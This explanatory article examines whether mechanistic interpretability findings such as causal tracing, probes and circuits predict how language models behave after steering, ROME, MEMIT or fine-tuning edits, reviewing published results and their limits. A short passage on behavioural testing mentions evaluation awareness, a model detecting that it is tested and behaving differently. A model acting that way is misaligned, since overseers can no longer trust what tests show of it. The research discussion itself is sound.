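# Whether mechanistic interpretability predicts how an edited language model will behave

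## What it means to predict the effect of an edit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for a given input, to work out which parts produce which behaviour. Much of this work now concerns large language models. Part of its appeal is that an engineer who knows which part of a model produces an unwanted behaviour could, in principle, change only that part. An edit is any deliberate change to a trained model's weights or activations. It is an open question whether findings about a model's internals let anyone predict, before making an edit, how the edited model will behave.

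When Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, computes the determinant of one 4×4 matrix, it gets every product and sum right but writes one minus sign where the method requires a plus, so it gets 323 instead of 83. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) collected errors of this kind from five open models, on determinants and on integration by parts, and traced which layers (the successive stages of the network) write the wrong sign. In 70 to 100 per cent of the clear-cut errors, depending on model and task, the push towards the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network.

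They then subtracted a fixed vector that stands for "minus" at the layers they had identified, and counted how often the model switched to a plus. On new cases of integration by parts, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B switched in 13 of 14. Microsoft's Phi-4 switched in about 4 per cent of cases on either task, although its errors were the most sharply localised of the five models. Someone who had only the map of layers would probably have predicted that Phi-4 would switch most often.

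Agarwal and colleagues predicted that Phi would barely move. They fixed 29 predictions with pass marks before scoring the fresh cases, and 23 came true, including this one. But they had already studied 1,000 other cases from the same models. They also attribute Phi's resistance to how it writes the sign (across some fifteen layers, by a very wide margin), not where. Fewer experiments separate these two things than one might expect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that many studies assume mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems, and call that assumption largely untested.

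### Inside a transformer block

All five models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of blocks. No block replaces it. Each one computes something and adds the result, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Writing $x$ for the residual stream at one position as it enters a block:

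$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x'))$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention layer, which also takes input from other positions. $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the feed-forward layer, which uses only the current position, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ is a rescaling step. The vector $x'$ is the stream between the two layers, and $x''$ is what the next block receives. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to write it next.

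Normalisation keeps the numbers that a layer reads within a steady range. In the common version called RMSNorm,

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th entry of $x$, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $g$ is a learned vector of scale factors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries first, and usually adds a learned offset at the end.

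Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains many heads that work side by side. Let $u_t$ be the normalised stream at position $t$. Each head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t = W_Q u_t$, a key $k_t = W_K u_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V u_t$. The head then computes

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts} v_s$$

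The product $q_t \cdot k_s$ is a score for how relevant position $s$ is to position $t$, and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Both $r$ and $s$ range over position $t$ and all positions before it. The first formula, a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{ts}$ that add up to one. The second takes the weighted sum of the values, and a fourth learned matrix $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the sum over all heads.

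The MLP layer works on each position separately. In the gated form that many recent models use, with $u$ for the normalised stream that it reads,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(u) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}u) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}u\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$W_{\mathrm{up}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ are learned matrices that map $u$ to a longer vector, and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ maps the product back to length $d$. The function $\mathrm{SiLU}$ acts on each entry $z$, and its output is close to zero when $z is strongly negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. So each entry of $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}u)$ is a gate that controls how much of the matching entry of $W_{\mathrm{up}}u$ gets through.

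A transformer is tractable to study because its components add their outputs together. The final vector is the starting vector plus the output of every head and every MLP layer, so a researcher can calculate how many logits each contributed to the written sign. Agarwal and colleagues found their layers in roughly this way. The contribution came from a handful of late MLP layers in every model except Phi, where it was spread out. This description is simplified. It leaves out normalisation, as do the equations in Barez and colleagues and in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods for changing models. Both papers also write out the plain MLP layer and mention the gated one only as a variant. The argument for dropping normalisation is that it does little more than rescale a fixed input. But an edit alters the input to every later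 layer, and the change may grow, shrink or take another route to the output.

### The edits and the findings

A weight edit changes numbers in the learned matrices, for example to change a single fact. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, and the optimiser determines which weights change unless the researcher restricts training to chosen layers. Unlearning uses either technique to remove knowledge or a capability. Ablation and steering change activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input. Steering adds a vector: $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is an activation, $v$ a chosen direction and $\alpha$ the dose (unrelated to the attention weights above). Subtracting the minus direction is steering with a negative dose.

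On the side of the findings, the basic experiment is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold" and "The opposite of big is" with "small". The researcher runs the model on the second sentence and stores its activations. She then runs it on the first, but at one component, say one MLP layer at one token position, she overwrites the activation with the stored one and lets everything after it proceed as usual. If the answer moves from "cold" towards "small", something that the answer depends on passes through that component. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, lightly simplified, the effect of a component or set of components $S$ on an input $x$ is

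$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}$ the replacement activation, and $M$ a score computed from the output, such as the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "small". With zero or an average as the replacement, the same procedure is an ablation. Repeated over layers, heads and positions it yields a map of where the behaviour depends on the network, and such a finding is a localisation. Causal tracing, which researchers use to look for stored facts, is one version of it.

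A circuit is a proposed set of connected components that together carry out a computation. To find one, researchers patch the connections between components and discard those that make little difference. They then test what remains by ablating it, which should destroy the behaviour, and by disabling everything else, which should preserve it. Small circuits seldom pass both tests, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour. An edit aimed at the circuit therefore leaves intact some of the components that produce the behaviour.

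A feature is a finer unit, a direction in activation space meant to stand for one concept. Researchers look for features because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One method trains a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that represents activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Another takes the average activation on examples with a property and subtracts the average on examples without it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled activations to predict whether some property holds.

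### Carrying information and changing behaviour

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden layers, but not that the model uses it. The classifier may have learned something that only correlates with the property, or no later layer may use the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares probes to thermometers stuck into the hidden layers.

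*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. Suppose the behaviour is refusing harmful requests. On the bottom rung, if activations at some layer differ between refused and answered requests, this shows only that refusal can be read from that layer. On the middle rung, if replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it would hold up against a new trick for getting round refusals. Claims on the top rung are about a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with.

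Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read more strongly than the method supports. They graded the claims by their verbs ("encodes", "mediates"), which researchers may use loosely, so the figure reflects the field's wording more than its errors. The wording still matters, though, when someone else bases an edit on the finding.

Researchers can also directly test the assumption that a direction that works for reading a property also works for changing the model's behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) takes the direction that a probe reads, freezes it, and adds it to the activations at a single site, in the same way for every model size and training checkpoint. If this does not change the output, the assumption has failed, though steering may still be possible by other means. A null result from removal is harder to interpret.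 Barez and colleagues point out that when researchers erase a property from the activations and the behaviour stays the same, the model may have held a second copy elsewhere.

### Why a successful edit does not confirm the finding

When a researcher locates a component, changes it and sees the model's behaviour change, the result does not by itself prove that the location was right, though it is tempting to conclude that it does. Sawant and Krejčí describe a similar working cycle as normal in the field, in which researchers take the network apart, form a hypothesis about what the parts do, then validate it, for instance by intervening. Zhang and colleagues organise the literature as a pipeline in which locating comes first, as diagnosis, and steering second, as treatment.

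But many wrong findings would pass this test. Several components may carry the same behaviour, so that editing any of them would have worked. A steering vector may mix several concepts, or it may work through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues therefore accept that a working vector can control the behaviour, but ask for further evidence (transfer to other kinds of input, effects confined to the concept) before anyone calls it the model's own variable. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which introduces a method for locating the features a fact runs through by comparing the model before and after an edit, similarly warns that "a localization can be wrong and still look convincing". On one side of its comparison, simply ranking features by influence did as well as the new score or better.

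A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. As far as anyone can tell, Phi's late layers do write the sign, yet the edit had almost no effect. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the result of an edit at a circuit's site depends both on whether the circuit was localised correctly and on how the rest of the network responds. For example, the network may self-repair, meaning that other parts of the model make up for an ablated one.

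A pragmatic school in interpretability, which Joshi and colleagues associate with the researcher Neel Nanda, proposes judging methods by their success on tasks that stand in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on those tasks but fail elsewhere. They cite weight edits that revert when someone rephrases the question. Their reply is fair when the edited model will receive untested inputs, but the pragmatic view seems stronger when the edit has a narrow, fully tested use.

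Barez and colleagues take a middle position. They write that identifying a mechanism and confirming it by intervention does not automatically give researchers reliable control, and that an intervention that works in one model or task may fail in another. They regard this as an open problem, not a fundamental barrier.

### Four tests of a prediction

A finding can be useful for prediction in some respects and useless in others, so it helps to hold four tests apart.

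The most basic prediction is about where to edit. An edit at the site that the finding picks out should do better than the same edit at a random site, and better than whatever an engineer would have done by default. In the sign experiments, a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 case in 923, so the choice of the minus direction clearly mattered. The default is often much harder to beat than a random edit. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes fine-tuning on an overseer's corrections to language-model agents. It compares an adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) restricted to the layers that a localisation had picked out with one that had no such restriction. The localised version counted as a success if it used at most a third of the trainable weights and either needed no more correction afterwards or did less damage elsewhere. It usually failed to beat ordinary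 fine-tuning by this standard, and two rules about when localisation would help, both written down beforehand, turned out to be false.

A stricter requirement is that larger internal effects should go with larger behavioural effects when the model is edited. Otherwise, the finding can at best predict whether an edit will have an effect, not how large it will be. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a direct check on LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact were also the best layers to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the localisation scores had dropped. Three localisation techniques agreed with one another on Dream, which was good evidence about where recall happens,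 but they were a poor guide to where to edit.

The size of an effect can also mislead because a real internal effect may still be too small to change behaviour. Phi's median lead for the wrong determinant sign was 17.8 logits, or odds of more than fifty million to one over the other sign. Averaging out the fifteen MLP layers most responsible for that lead reduced it by 1.34 logits. Stronger interventions cut the lead substantially but still did not change the sign Phi wrote.

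Predictions also have to hold on new inputs, including other phrasings, other tasks and cases not used in the search. Agarwal and colleagues held back 2,253 cases, which is more care than most studies take, but their results still varied by task. Every model was easier to flip on integration than on determinants. One layer in Google's Gemma supported whichever sign the model was writing in the integration task, but pushed towards minus on the errors in the determinant task. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open research question whether anyone can tell, before making an edit, which prompts it will carry over to.

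The last test is whether a prediction covers off-target effects, the changes in behaviour that nobody intended. On determinants, the dose of the vector that flipped about a third of Llama's wrong minus signs also broke 131 of 138 correct ones, but left all 72 correct plus signs intact. So the vector represented "minus" and had nothing to do with error. Some of this damage was predictable from the model's internals. In Qwen, certain layers push towards minus whatever the right answer is, which suggests that removing the push should break correct minus signs and spare correct plus signs. It broke 66 of 159 correct minus signs and none of the 29 correct plus signs. The same scheme is worse at predicting which models the edit will affect most. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector works on layers with a fixed push, while layers that amplify an existing choice resist it,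 yet Llama, their purest example of an amplifier, was easier to change than Qwen.

Barez and colleagues propose measuring this by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. The score depends on which control behaviours are chosen, because damage to any other behaviour does not lower it.

### What behavioural evaluation can observe

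Each of these tests ends with someone observing what the edited model does. Behavioural evaluation means testing a model $f$ by its outputs $f(x)$ on a finite set of chosen inputs $x$, without looking inside it. White-box evidence comes from the model's weights or activations, which outside testers often can't access. Behavioural tests are quicker and take fewer resources, and they can reveal any effect of an edit, even an unforeseen one, if some input in the set triggers it.

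Behavioural tests cover only the inputs in the test set. Two models can agree on all of them yet compute their answers differently, one of them by a shortcut that fails on other inputs. A test can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The results apply only to the weights that were tested and may not hold after those weights change. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for models that keep learning after release, but it applies to any edit.

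The observed behaviour can also be narrower than it looks. In the sign experiments, Agarwal and colleagues replayed each model's own solution up to the critical point and recorded only the next token, which gave the sign. The results agreed with a small check in which the models continued writing freely. At high doses, however, the full solutions of about 4,000 characters often ended without a readable final answer, so the experimenters could not measure at scale how often a corrected sign led to a correct determinant.

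## Changing a stored fact

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. Facts have become the standard case for locating something in a model and then changing it, because anyone can check whether the answer changed. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method for finding facts, and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for overwriting them. The paper treats a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle), and an edit replaces the object.

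### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing is activation patching with three runs of the model. In the first run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and records its activations. In the second, she adds random noise to the input vectors for the subject's tokens, which blurs "Space Needle" and makes "Seattle" less likely. In the third, she adds the same noise but puts back one activation from the first run, at one layer and one token position. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers for the correct object $o$:

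$$\mathrm{IE} = p_{\text{restored}}(o) - p_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the MLP layers. Restoring their outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. A second peak appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its prediction there. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve the subject's properties at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle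 MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Causal tracing is less precise than a map of single layers suggests. Restoring a single MLP layer has so little effect that researchers usually restore a window of five or ten neighbouring layers at once.

ROME changes a single matrix, the $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ of one MLP layer, written $W$ from here on. Meng and colleagues read its multiplication by a vector of intermediate values $k$ as a lookup, in which the key $k$ identifies the subject and the value $Wk$ carries its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first compute the subject's key $k_*$, averaged over several texts that end with its name. They then use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The last step is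 to find a new matrix that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. This has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys usually vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The added term is the product of one column and one row, hence "rank one". Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the layer's output shifts by

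$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

so the edit leaks onto other subjects to the extent that their keys resemble the edited one. The formula gives the leak at this layer in advance, though it doesn't give the effect on the final answer. Nothing in the procedure requires the old fact to be in the chosen layer, either. The optimiser only needs some output vector there from which the rest of the network will produce "Paris".

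To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with questions about similar subjects. They made 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and checked after each one whether the model gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. It almost always did on the edited prompt, and it did on 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. The edits should not affect similar subjects, and there the model gave the true object the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9 per cent on paraphrases but only 40.4 per cent on similar subjects. They also tried the ROME edit at different tokens and layers, and it worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, much as the trace suggested. They took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores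 facts and how.

A successor, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used tracing to pick layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and gave each layer a roughly equal share of the change. The update to one layer is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the gap between the values wanted and the values the old matrix returns, and $C_0$ stands for the keys already in use. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of one objective: ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise between new and old pairs.

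### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The match Meng and colleagues saw was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the trace of an individual fact shows where to edit that fact. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For many of these facts, the trace peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range they give for ROME and MEMIT edits, which is layers 4 to 9.

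For each fact they expressed the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that a layer restores. With the Space Needle, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so an effect of 0.5 would mean a recovery to about 0.46. They then inserted the false object with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn, and measured each edit with a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

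The score is the increase in the probability of the false object divided by the largest possible increase. It is 0 if the edit left that probability unchanged and 1 if the edit raised it to 100%.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, were no easier to overwrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at that layer and close to zero at most others. Hase and colleagues also used regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each quantity explained ($R^2$). The choice of layer alone explained 0.947, and the tracing effect alone explained 0.016. Together they explained 0.948, so adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained only another 0.1 percentage points of the variation.

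ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation is presumably between the last layer and the others. The $R^2$ of 0.947 may therefore reflect little more than the lower score at the last layer. A regression on layer alone missed the rewrite score by only 0.02 on average, which left hardly anything for a trace to predict within a layer.

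Several of the paper's robustness checks, such as changing the tracing window or setting activations to zero instead of restoring them, don't help with this because they keep ROME and the rewrite score, and so probably keep the ceiling. In the useful checks, where results have more room to vary, Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and how far predictions about similar subjects stayed the same (the neighbourhood score), and repeated the tests with constrained fine-tuning in place of ROME.

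| Edit and score | $R^2$, layer | $R^2$, tracing effect | $R^2$, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| ROME, neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, rewrite | 0.756 | 0.062 | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, paraphrase | 0.061 | 0.005 | 0.063 |

With ROME and paraphrases, the layer leaves 72 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the trace explains about 2 percentage points of that. With fine-tuning and paraphrases, the layer leaves 94 per cent unexplained, and the trace explains almost none of it. Some of the unexplained variation is surely noise that no measurement could predict. Still, the objection weakens the headline correlation much more than it weakens the conclusion.

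Another possibility is that the traces are sound but were compared with the wrong kind of edit. Tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing problem. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the original task was to make the model say "Sweden". Tracing Reversal trains the model to give the answer it gave when noise was added to the subject. Fact Erasure makes "Spain" less likely, and Fact Amplification makes it more likely. Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and trains the model to say "Spain" anyway.

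Only Fact Forcing restored a noticeable link, and only with fine-tuning. The trace raised $R^2$ from 0.697 to 0.724 for edits to one layer, and from 0.634 to 0.666 for edits to five. It never added more than 0.003 for Fact Erasure, where one might have expected a fact's location to matter most.

The set-up of Fact Forcing suggests why traces predict editing success better there than in the ordinary task. A strong trace at a layer shows that some output from that layer can restore the true answer on the noised prompt. Fact Forcing needs weights that produce such an output on the same kind of prompt, so the trace has already shown that a solution exists. In the ordinary task, the model gets a clean prompt and must produce something new, and nearly any layer can be edited to make it do so. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose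 one.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but that where best to intervene to change the model's output is a separate question. This is plausible because a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh what five or ten others contributed. They write that many layers could store a fact, "and it happens that some do". They find this puzzling because shuffling a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Meng and colleagues, however, had based their conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable on a report that shuffling does little harm.

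Tracing still had some value as a guide. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the last subject token, and ROME works better at that token than at other positions. They tested only short factual prompts, on two models with at most six billion parameters.

### Successful edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how far a successful edit supports a localisation, using truthfulness rather than a single fact. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true from false answers to questions that people often get wrong. Adding a "truthful minus untruthful" vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding one at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual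 standard, this controlled comparison is good evidence that truthfulness is localised in the 16 selected heads.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the vector with the best edit they could find. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers but let the training change only the outputs of the chosen heads. Training only the probed heads worked about as well as training every head. Training only the random heads often worked just as well, although editing them had failed before. They also trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched full training even though none of the 5 had stood out in the probes.

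The earlier contrast seems to have arisen because the first edit was weak. The probe and the vector both come from the same activations, so a head that gives a poor probe also gives a noisy vector. The localisation predicted the effects of editing with that vector well, but it did not predict those of an optimised edit, and ROME's value vector also comes from an optimiser. What a head can be trained to do is no guide to what it does in the unedited model, but defending the probe's finding on that ground means the edit can no longer count as evidence for it. The probed heads did keep a slight edge when the researchers scored the probabilities of fixed answers, but not when the model wrote its own.

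The evidence is less clear for toxic language. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, collected about 1,300 harmless-looking prompts that GPT-2 XL tends to continue with abuse. They added noise to the most toxic-sounding phrase in each prompt and traced which layers most affected the first toxic word of the reply. The effect was strongest in the first six layers. They then used a MEMIT-style edit to replace the toxic continuation with a stock refusal, either in the traced layers or in randomly chosen ones.

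Before editing, 62.9 per cent of the model's continuations were toxic. Editing several traced layers lowered this to 53.4 per cent, and editing several random layers lowered it to 28.6 per cent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 78 to about 106 in both cases. However, Das and colleagues saw the text break down after the random edits, and a language model they used as a judge rated it less coherent. Broken text is seldom abusive, so damage to the model may explain part of the drop in toxicity.

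The comparison also changed when Das and colleagues deleted the toxic continuation instead of replacing it. On about 100 prompts, deletion in random early layers left 19.4 per cent of continuations toxic at a perplexity of 126. Deletion in the traced layers left 22.3 per cent toxic at a perplexity of 102, with slightly more coherent text. They conclude that tracing is informative for deletion, which is the reverse of what Hase and colleagues found for erasing facts. They used one old model and did not test the edits on other prompts, so the findings are not secure for either replacement or deletion.

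One reason editing layers outside the traced range might work is that toxicity is encoded in more than one layer. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) compared the main directions associated with toxicity in different layers of GPT-2 and found much the same words in each. Edits to the higher layers reduced toxicity and barely changed perplexity.

### Evidence from newer models

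Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, traces 100 CounterFact prompts in each of six models and edits the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. In its traces of Qwen3, the peak effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. A layer chosen before fine-tuning may therefore not be the one that tracing would identify afterwards.

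The layer where the trace peaks can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an interactive tool for tracing and editing, traced the fact linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris in three phrasings and found peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20. For the Space Needle, two phrasings gave layers 14 and 18. These are only a few examples, but anyone using a method that edits one layer would have to choose among the layers found.

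In newer work that compares traced layers with a default choice, the gain from tracing is small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested layer choices in Google's Gemma 3, using a trained network to compute the weight change. Editing the traced layers instead of the default last three raised the success rate from 94.8 to 95.2 per cent. It also raised the score on one of two generalisation tests by four points, but lowered the score by two points on one of two tests of whether other knowledge was preserved. Choosing layers separately for each input gave a higher success rate than either method, though it did not do better on every score.

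The best evidence that tracing predicts where edits will work comes from models that take speech as input. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. For instance, in the part of the model that handles text, edits at the last word of the subject worked better than edits at the first.

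These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hase and colleagues asked about single facts, while the speech result and the original layer sweep concern averages over many facts. The near-perfect match in the LLaDA diffusion model also compares whole layers. An engineer might therefore use tracing once, to find a promising region and token position in an unfamiliar model, and ignore the traces of individual facts. Even this use is not reliable in every model, since the match in Dream was weak. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* ultimately chose its layers by trying edits and measuring the results.

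### When a fact counts as changed

All of these comparisons depend on what counts as success. If the Space Needle moved to Paris, other facts would have to change too, such as which country it is in and which landmarks Seattle has. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The key-value picture predicts this, because the edit changes what one layer adds when the model reads the end of "Space Needle", and a prompt that starts from Seattle never produces that key.

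It is harder to predict how an edit will affect the subject's other properties. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This detail fits the edit but is made up, and Meng and colleagues warn that edited models will guess like this. Hase and colleagues tried to measure such drift by checking how well an edited model still predicted the descriptions of the subject it had generated before the edit. Editing later layers generally did better on this measure than editing early ones, roughly the reverse of the ranking on the other scores, so the best layer to edit depends on which side effects one cares about.

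General rules add a further difficulty. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J in three forms. The traces peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and at layers 13 to 15 for particular instances. The paper's editing method therefore changes both groups of layers. The separate peaks may not have made this necessary, since the doubt about inferring edits from traces applies here too.

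Damage also builds up over many edits. Meng and colleagues compared MEMIT with ROME on 10,000 facts in GPT-J. Before any edit, the model correctly answered 26.4 per cent of questions about those facts and 27.0 per cent of unrelated questions. After ROME edited the facts one at a time, the scores fell to 21.0 and 0.9 per cent, so the model did worse even on the facts ROME was meant to correct. After MEMIT edited them in a single batch, the scores were 96.7 and 26.6 per cent.

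*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested ROME and MEMIT by making edits one at a time. With both methods, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse, though with MEMIT it forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. ROME kept inserting each new fact perfectly until the model abruptly collapsed, so checking only the latest edit would have given no warning.

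A sharp increase in the size of a layer's weights may be a sign that an edit will damage the model. *WilKE* (2024) examined edits that wreck a model when ROME makes them at its preset layer, which is layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in GPT-J. These edits sharply increase the size of that layer's weights, but making them at other layers does not always cause as large an increase. An engineer can measure the increase before running any prompts and use it to predict damage without knowing where the model stored the fact.

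How researchers score answers matters as much as any of this. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to ordinary quiz questions that a model had got wrong. Under the field's usual scoring, the methods succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. When Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model from Meta, had to answer freely, they succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on average. Two methods that barely worked pull this average down, but a corrected version of ROME still fell from 95.5 to 58.5 per cent.

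Yang and colleagues traced the gap to two testing practices. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester checks each token the model predicts but feeds it the correct token before the next prediction, so an early mistake doesn't affect later ones. The other is cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. In a controlled test of ROME on Llama-3-8b, with a prompt that included instructions, dropping teacher forcing lowered the score from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent. Letting the model stop by itself lowered the score on a stricter measure from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent, so the cut-off inflated ROME's results more than teacher forcing did. Edited models would give the right answer and then keep generating text. One named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name.

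Localisation-based editing also has less of an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning when models answer freely. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a simple fine-tuning method scored 61.1 per cent, slightly above ROME. The two were about level on Mistral-7b, and ROME was ahead on Llama-3-8b, with 69.1 per cent against 56.0. After 1,000 edits in a row, fine-tuning still averaged 40.5 per cent over the three models, while ROME scored 0.1 per cent on each. MEMIT scored at most 0.2 per cent when it made those edits one at a time. It did best with all 1,000 in one batch, but no method reached 30 per cent in the batch tests.

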